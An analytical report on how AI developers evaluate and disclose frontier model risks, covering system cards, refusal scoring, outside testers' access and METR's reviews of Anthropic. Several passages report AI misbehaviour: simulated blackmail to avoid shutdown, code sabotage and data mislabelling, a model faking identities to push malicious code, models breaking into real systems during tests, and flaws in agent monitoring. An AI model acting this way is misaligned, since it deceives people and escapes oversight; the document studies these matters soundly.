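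The tests of Astra show how much a rating can depend on the set-up and the choice of targets. OpenAI's own experts let the model run up to 64 helper agents with web access and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra without public internet access. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the targets were different, but Irregular's results alone would have made a weaker case for the Critical rating.

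A "below threshold" result is therefore more reassuring when the company gave its model good tools and plenty of time than when it only asked the model a list of questions.

### What to do about refusals

Testers differ in how they score a model's refusals. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra faced 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but it had declined to fully answer about 16 questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests, a method that would give Astra about 86% here.

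The choice between these methods determines whether the model passes, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which method the developer used. OpenAI's upper bound is the cautious choice, although it almost certainly overstates the model's knowledge.

Testing a helpful-only model should avoid the problem, but it creates others. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for its work with experts and some automated biology tests, and the final version for the rest. The earlier snapshot differed slightly from the released model and still refused occasionally. OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored slightly lower than the ordinary version at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40), and OpenAI reported the higher score. Running both versions and keeping the better result is probably the safest approach, but it makes the result harder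 to compare with one from a company that ran only one version.

### Results before and after safeguards

If a company publishes only results from tests with the safeguards on, a low score could mean either that the model has little dangerous capability or that the safeguards blocked much of it. The model would be far more dangerous in the second case if the safeguards failed.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 article by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one kind of result. The researchers compared four models that newer ones have since replaced. They first tested knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, using questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests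 that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with fewer than 15%.

GPT-4o and o1 looked equally dangerous on the knowledge test alone, but the second test showed a difference between them. The case study makes this point well but is weak evidence about the actual danger, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, used chemistry questions as a rough substitute, and chose their risk thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance only for illustration.

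Reporting has improved since then, at least at the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of capability and of safeguards in September 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show the difference between the two kinds of test clearly, because they are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic measured cyber ability on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In Fable 5.1, filters pass suspicious cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The filters consistently intervened in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company considers Fable 5.1 about as capable as Opus 4.8 on such tasks and published no separate cyber scores for it.

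Safeguards can also distort scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, ran the earlier Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 56% and fell from second place to 94th.

The number of attempts affects safeguard results too, but in the opposite direction. OpenAI tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, and Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, and about a 98% chance against its predecessor. Safeguards can therefore look much stronger when a company reports resistance to a single attempt than when it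 reports resistance to a hundred.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct comparison. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared the results with those for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

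OpenAI found no overall winner. The Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although they matched o3 in one scenario once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

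Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's half of the exercise. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, but none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI accepted that the tests had found areas for improvement, and it pointed to progress in GPT-5, which it had already launched.

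Using the same tests on both companies' models removed one obstacle to comparison, but the tests were not neutral. OpenAI's staff had found some of the hostile conversations by probing OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude's lead on those tests is therefore weak evidence, since testers probing Claude might have found different weaknesses. OpenAI warned against "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons" because each company knew its own models better. The exercise also examined how models tend to behave, not whether they could help make a weapon or break into a network, and it covered only models already public.

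Such exchanges also depend on goodwill between rivals. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

### Later tests across developers

Some later work has also run several companies' models through the same situations. In 2025, researchers, including some from Anthropic, reported that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail a user in a simulation to avoid being shut down. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), described four new kinds of failure in frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. The team included a researcher from UK AISI as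 well as Anthropic staff. Case studies like these can show that a model is capable of bad behaviour, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies by how often their models misbehave.

UK AISI's own cyber tests allow a cleaner comparison because one outside body gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview the same tasks. *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*, an automatically updated news page, reports that the institute used 95 hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on those the institute classed as expert level, and Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time. The scores are close enough to treat as a tie, at least on short, self-contained challenges like these. Yet Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 after rating it below Critical.

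## What do developers disclose, and when?

Comparisons like these depend on what developers publish and when. If a system card comes out with the model, outside researchers can look for gaps in the testing before many people rely on the model. If the card comes out a month later, the public will have used the model for a month before anyone outside the company can review how it was tested. In 2025, three launches led to arguments over late or missing documents.

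### Three disputed launches in 2025

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken several promises, including the White House commitments of 2023. Google replied that it had tested the model internally, but did not answer when the magazine asked whether the British or American government institute had also tested it. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

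Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. It was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager". The first version did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not identify them. Google later published a longer technical report on the whole model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

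Google said it would publish a full report only once per model family. According to Fortune, Bankston worried that this could leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

The "experimental" label was a weak reason for the delay. Google later revised its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* to call the model described in the April card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". People had therefore been using the same model since March, and the label had not changed what they could do with it.

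OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, telling reporters that it was "not a frontier model". This is a better argument than Google's, since a model that is weaker than those already available should add little danger. But a weaker model may still be more willing to help with harmful requests. When OpenAI's competitor Anthropic tested its public models that summer, it found GPT-4.1 more willing to assist with misuse than the more capable o3. The public learned this from Anthropic about four months after GPT-4.1 launched.

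xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a system card. It had published one by 19 September, because xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which has that date, reuses a refusal test from "our Grok 4 model card". The test measures whether a model agrees to help with serious crimes such as hacking or making weapons. It does not measure how useful the help would be.

Late documentation does more harm when a model is open-weight, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if the documentation reveals a problem. Fortune noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4, an open-weight model released the same month, was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism.

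### Flagship releases in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing system cards with their flagship models, and Google was publishing far more than it had in April 2025. The table compares the date people outside the company first got access to each model with the date of its safety document.

| Model | First outside access | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card on 16 April 2025 |
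| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Model card by 19 September 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Model card the same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | System card the same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, for selected cyber defenders | Model card dated 13 October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | System card with the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | System card the same day |

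OpenAI gave the most advance notice, at least for GPT-6 Astra, warning in August that the model might receive a Critical rating. Two days before launch, it confirmed the rating, promised a system card, and said it would limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Users and security teams therefore knew about the main danger before the release.

In the card that followed, OpenAI named some of the outside testers. It said UK AISI and Apollo Research tested the model's alignment. UK AISI also tested the model's "monitorability", meaning how well people or other software can detect misbehaviour by watching it work.

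OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, to the public on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that day, covers biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, safeguards and internal deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk, but only Astra High for self-improvement. UK AISI published its account of the network tests two weeks after launch, so early users had to rely on OpenAI's judgement for longer than the table suggests.

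Google's documents have changed the most. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research, and describes independent testing for the first three. It also addresses whether the model might notice it was being tested and deliberately do badly. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had begun to automate parts of the work.

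A year earlier, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered the same main areas but described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, credited Google for publishing safety results with Gemini 3 rather than a month later, but complained that the company still did not name its outside testers. OpenAI names UK AISI and Apollo Research in its section headings, while Google's headings for Argon refer only to "Independent External Safety Testing".

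Google now publishes cards for many smaller models too. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has 16 entries for Gemini models dated between February and early November 2026. The list still reflects the idea of an exemption for experimental models. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card there because, according to a footnote, it "was released as an experimental model only". The list also had no card for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) announced on 28 October. That is not evidence of a late card, because the list's newest entry was dated 5 November and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 10 November.

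Anthropic has published system cards with its recent models, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers to one for detailed safety results. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a dated list of corrections to that model's card. Anthropic had put the wrong model's name on figures in three sections and given the wrong setting for one of the model's best results. None of these mistakes changed a safety conclusion, but because cards can change after release, readers need to know which version someone is quoting. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 also has a change log.

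Important results can be hard to find among the routine ones in a long card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through OpenAI's card section by section within four days of its release. He skipped many results because they looked exactly as he expected, though he thought a card should include them in case something goes wrong. Most users will not read a card this closely, so they depend on a few people with the time and knowledge to do it.

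### Other developers

xAI has published cards regularly since the Grok 4 dispute. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes the method and results for each risk it covers. People can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI tested the single agent unless it stated otherwise. This matters because a group of agents may solve a problem that one cannot. A user could therefore get more capable help than the published scores suggest.

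The Future of Life Institute graded each of the nine companies in its summer index on information sharing. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D-. The grades also reflect factors such as incident reporting and lobbying on safety laws, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of system cards.

The index's evidence predates Meta's Muse Wonder and Mistral's Large 4, an open-weight model. The index also did not cover Amazon, which makes Ergo, or Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro.

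### Restricted release

In spring 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to selected organisations but not to the public. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model's searches for unknown software flaws cost as little as $50 a run. At that price, a thousand runs would cost about $50,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Restricting access gave defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool.

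Anthropic then made this a regular arrangement, with two versions of each model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Mythos 5 went first to partners in the Project Glasswing programme, while the public got Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards. Those safeguards did not satisfy the US government at first, and within days of the public release the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 for general use.

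Its competitors have similar programmes. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, describes Google's Fairwind Program, which gave selected cyber defenders first access to Argon. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* identifies OpenAI's Daybreak as another such programme. The analysts conclude that developers deliberately keep the best model a business can buy off the shelf a step behind what they know their models can do.

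Restricted release also makes it harder to decide when a safety document is due. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google gave Argon to cyber defenders on 30 September and planned to widen access after more testing. The model card and Google's main explanation of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), are both dated 13 October. Google's list gives the date of the latest update, so an earlier version of the card may have existed. If none did, the first users had the model for 13 days before the public could read about its risks.

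This kind of delay is easier to defend than the one in 2025. Google had vetted the first users, a small group of security specialists, and was still testing. But they had the version without the usual guardrails, which could do the most harm if someone stole or misused it. A short public notice on the day access begins, followed by the full results, would reduce the gap without giving attackers much help. OpenAI did something similar before launching GPT-6 Astra.

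Developers can publish test results for a model even when they restrict access to it. Anthropic's system card for its September models covered both the restricted Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1, so people who could not use Mythos 5.1 could still read its cyber scores. They could not repeat the tests on Mythos 5.1, and if they ran them on Fable 5.1, the older model that handles suspicious requests would often have answered instead.

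### The AI Transparency Atlas

A document's release date is not a measure of its completeness. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to measure completeness across many developers. They began by reading the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section titles. Usage information appeared under 97 different titles, and evaluation information under 52.

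The Hugging Face cards covered technical matters much better than safety. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its performance measures and the computing power it needed. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% mentioned bias or unsuitable uses. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

The researchers then built a 100-point scoring system. Safety evaluation accounts for 25 points and critical risks for 20, including five for cyberattacks and five for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training data and basic details about the model account for 15 points each. The remaining 25 points cover topics such as intended uses, hardware and steps to reduce risk. The paper refers to 23 subsections, although its scoring table lists 36.

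For each item, the scoring software searched the web for public documents about the model. Three language models then independently labelled the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority decided the label. Scoring 50 models, including image models and open-source ones, cost less than $3 in total.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest losses were on deception, where the models lost 148 points between them, followed by hallucinations with 124 and child safety with 116. Each of these items is worth four points per model. If all 50 models counted, the most they could lose on any one item was 200 points, so they lost about three-quarters of the points available for deception.

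Mamirov and colleagues' study is good evidence that model documentation is inconsistent, but weaker evidence about which frontier developer is most open. Most of the 100 Hugging Face cards describe ordinary models, and the developer of a small image classifier has little reason to report on deception. Frontier developers often disclose more about safety than about how they built the model. Anthropic published a long system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

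xAI's position near the top also shows how much a score depends on what the scoring system includes. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade overall, partly because it had published nothing on automated AI research. The Atlas has no item for automated AI research, so the omission cost xAI nothing. Results from red-teaming are worth one point, which means that a developer could leave out its outside testers entirely and barely lower its score.

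The automatic method has limits too. The researchers ran it on many kinds of model, which shows that it can handle varied documents but not that its labels match an expert's. It also measures whether a document is complete, not whether it is true, and a detailed account of a weak test can get a full score. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies might write their documents to raise their scores, and hope to reduce this by comparing companies with one another and following their documents over time.

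### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, and the clearest is to prevent misuse. For example, a full record of any successful attempt in Anthropic's DNA-screening test would have been a guide for attackers. Publishing test questions also makes them less useful, because the answers may end up in later models' training data.

Security can also be a reason to withhold details. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Publishing the details before hospitals had installed a fix would have put patients at risk. Similarly, a list of the attacks that a developer's monitors miss would show people how to evade the monitors. Most of these reasons weaken with time. A company can describe a software flaw once most users have fixed it, and a gap in its monitoring once it has closed the gap.

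Trade secrets are harder to weigh. Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed documents can reveal a company's training methods, data sources and design choices to its competitors. A developer that spends heavily on a better training method has an ordinary commercial interest in protecting it. But outsiders need some of this information to interpret safety results. For example, they could not check OpenAI's suspicion that training data had inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench, because they did not know what the data contained.

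None of these reasons accounts for everything developers leave out. A company can publish how many attempts it allowed, how it counted refusals, which version of the model it tested and what score would have triggered stronger safeguards without revealing a dangerous question. OpenAI published much of this information for Astra's multiple-choice test on biological weapons while keeping the questions private.

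Naming outside testers is usually harmless too. A government institute may sometimes ask for confidentiality, but OpenAI names testers in its system cards. Mowshowitz argues that named testers can confirm what a company reports about their work. Unlike anonymous testers, they also risk their reputation if they stay silent about a misleading summary.

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that system cards have become part of how companies answer to the public for their models, even when the evidence most important to a decision is not public. This fairly describes OpenAI's largest alignment test for GPT-6 Astra, which simulated more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of its coding tool, Codex. Futurum Group reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.

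The result is encouraging, and the test used realistic work instead of invented puzzles. But fewer warnings could mean either that the model behaved better or that the monitor missed more of what the model did. Readers would need to see the tasks and the model's actions to know which, so a longer system card would not be enough. OpenAI has good reason not to publish its staff's code, but it could show an outside tester a sample, including tasks that produced no warning.

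## How much can outside testers see and publish?

The value of an outside tester's verdict depends on how deeply the tester can examine the model, how much time the developer allows, how much the developer shares about its own tests, and whether the tester can publish the results. A serious limit on any one of these can cancel the benefit of the others. Three months of complete access does little for the public if the tester cannot publish. A tester that is free to publish but has only two days with the ordinary product could honestly report a score that is far too low.

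### From black-box to white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, and sometimes also the reasoning the model writes out before answering (its chain of thought). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the model's internal calculations, and lets testers train the model further.

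Deeper access can reveal dangers that testers would otherwise miss. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer to a question. A black-box tester who asks the question 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.99^100). A grey-box tester can read the probability from a single response.

Black-box testers can still learn a good deal if the developer switches off its filters and supplies a helpful-only model. The chain of thought helps too, because it can show whether a model failed at a task or declined to do it. Testers with no access before release are in a much weaker position because they have to use the public product, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do and whose request limits may stop them from running enough trials.

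The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three overall levels of access to fill this gap.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | "Best practice" |
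| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

The researchers matched the levels to the Code's terms themselves, and they expect the standards to change. They matched black-box access with minimal information to "best practice", which gives a fair idea of how little outside testers usually get. The levels don't cover publication, so a tester could have AL3 access and still be unable to tell anyone what it found.

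### Time and information

Outside testers usually get only days with a model, according to Charnock and colleagues. In 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments, however, last more than 20 working days.

A few days can be enough for a test that is ready to run. UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it had already built its simulated network. Four days, however, leaves little time to design a new test around something unexpected or to redo a test after a mistake. Longer access requires more support from the developer's staff and may delay a launch.

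Testers with more time can also examine systems other than the model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group. The two groups found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

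Outsiders can look for mistakes in a developer's own tests if they have information about them. Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report assessing how much danger its models pose. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

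METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material. It found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A statement that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have left out these criticisms, which were the most useful part of the review.

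### Security objections

Developers have reason to worry about giving outsiders deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that testers could use the probabilities from grey-box access to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Testers who can retrain the model and study its filters would learn how to defeat them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

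The researchers think developers can manage most of these risks. A controlled interface can give testers some grey-box and white-box tools without handing over the model. Companies can also use temporary accounts, activity logs, staff screening and document rooms on their own premises, as other industries do. Newer tools could let outsiders run calculations on private data without seeing it, but they are still cumbersome.

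These measures guard against theft better than they stop testers from sharing what they have learned. Companies rely on non-disclosure agreements to prevent such sharing, but an agreement that stops a tester from passing on trade secrets may also stop it from warning the public, unless the contract protects its right to publish.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite outside tests that no law requires. This is one of their weaker arguments, because a company's choice to let testers question its model for a week doesn't show that it would gain from letting them retrain it for a month.

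The tests can also go wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5, during a test by UK AISI, created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Each additional organisation that runs a capable model without safeguards needs a reliable way to isolate it, as well as trustworthy staff.

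Those incidents are also evidence for outside scrutiny. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three of the four cases. It found the fourth only after it began assembling records to share with METR and noticed a set its search had missed.

### Outside testers at nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's summer index shows how much outside testing varied among the nine companies by June 2026. The table names the outside organisations that the institute lists for biological, chemical and cyber tests of each company's flagship model.

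| Developer and model | Biological and chemical tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Dyno Therapeutics, as a partner on one test | UK AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio and CAISI | Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Panoplia Laboratories, for a laboratory trial; other testers unnamed | Testers unnamed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None listed | None listed |
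| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI had the widest range of named testers, which the Future of Life Institute gives as one reason it led on risk assessment. A reviewer described Anthropic's use of outsiders as a "minimal external footprint". The institute credited Meta with more outside testing than before, although its evidence on biological, chemical and cyber risks includes no named outside tester for Muse Spark. These tests also took place at different stages of a model's life, and OpenAI disclosed that some finished only after broad internal use had begun.

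The number of named testers is a rough measure of the quality of outside testing. One tester with a month and a helpful-only model may learn more than three who each have two days with the ordinary version. Naming testers still matters, because nobody outside Google can ask Gemini's unnamed testers what they found, how long they had or whether they agree with the company's summary.

The institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers, which it considers a limit on their independence. It also found that other companies revealed little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish. Its 2026 survey asked companies about each evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence.

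Payment alone is a poor reason to dismiss a result. Testing takes skilled people and expensive computing, and companies in other industries routinely pay for their own inspections. The danger is greater when the developer also chooses the tester, can decline to renew the contract and has the final say over what the tester publishes. Readers need to know about all of these, but the index shows that companies seldom disclose all of this.

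### Who has the final say over publication?

Safety frameworks give outsiders little assurance about what they can see or publish. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and concluded that the frameworks may be better suited to improving a company's own practice than to holding it accountable. In practice, the right to publish depends on the terms of each project. METR is unusually open about its terms, so its work with Anthropic and other developers shows how much such terms can differ.

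In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company would deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

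Anthropic had more power over a review that METR published on 20 October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. This is reassuring about that review but less so about the arrangement, because the public may never learn that a vetoed review existed. Readers therefore cannot tell from published reviews how often a veto changes what the public hears.

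Anthropic has since given up its veto under a closer arrangement with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic said it could not share everything relevant to safety with the public, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

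*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in more detail. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

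Evaluators' right to comment on redactions is an improvement. Readers usually cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result, but an evaluator who has read it can say which is more likely.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, without the access that the company announced that month. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low.

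METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as future models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too.

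Even this limited access let METR see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement with Anthropic is therefore some evidence that the risk was low, but it does not count as a second, independent measurement.

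### The November assessment and its redactions

METR went much further in its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that the evaluators worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

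*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and the difference between them shows why this access mattered. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

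Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a doubling. The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

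According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

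Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence could help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue, which past test scores cannot settle.

METR did publish its analysis of those scores, so readers can see how much the result depends on the method. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers fit their models more closely to the tests.

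METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers get only one group's interpretation and can't test the others. A trusted evaluator's summary might be an adequate substitute if the hidden evidence pointed clearly in one direction.

Anthropic still had a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how a leading developer speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and METR was assessing the dangers of that acceleration. As a compromise, a second evaluator could read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion. This would tell readers whether another expert agreed without revealing more to competitors.

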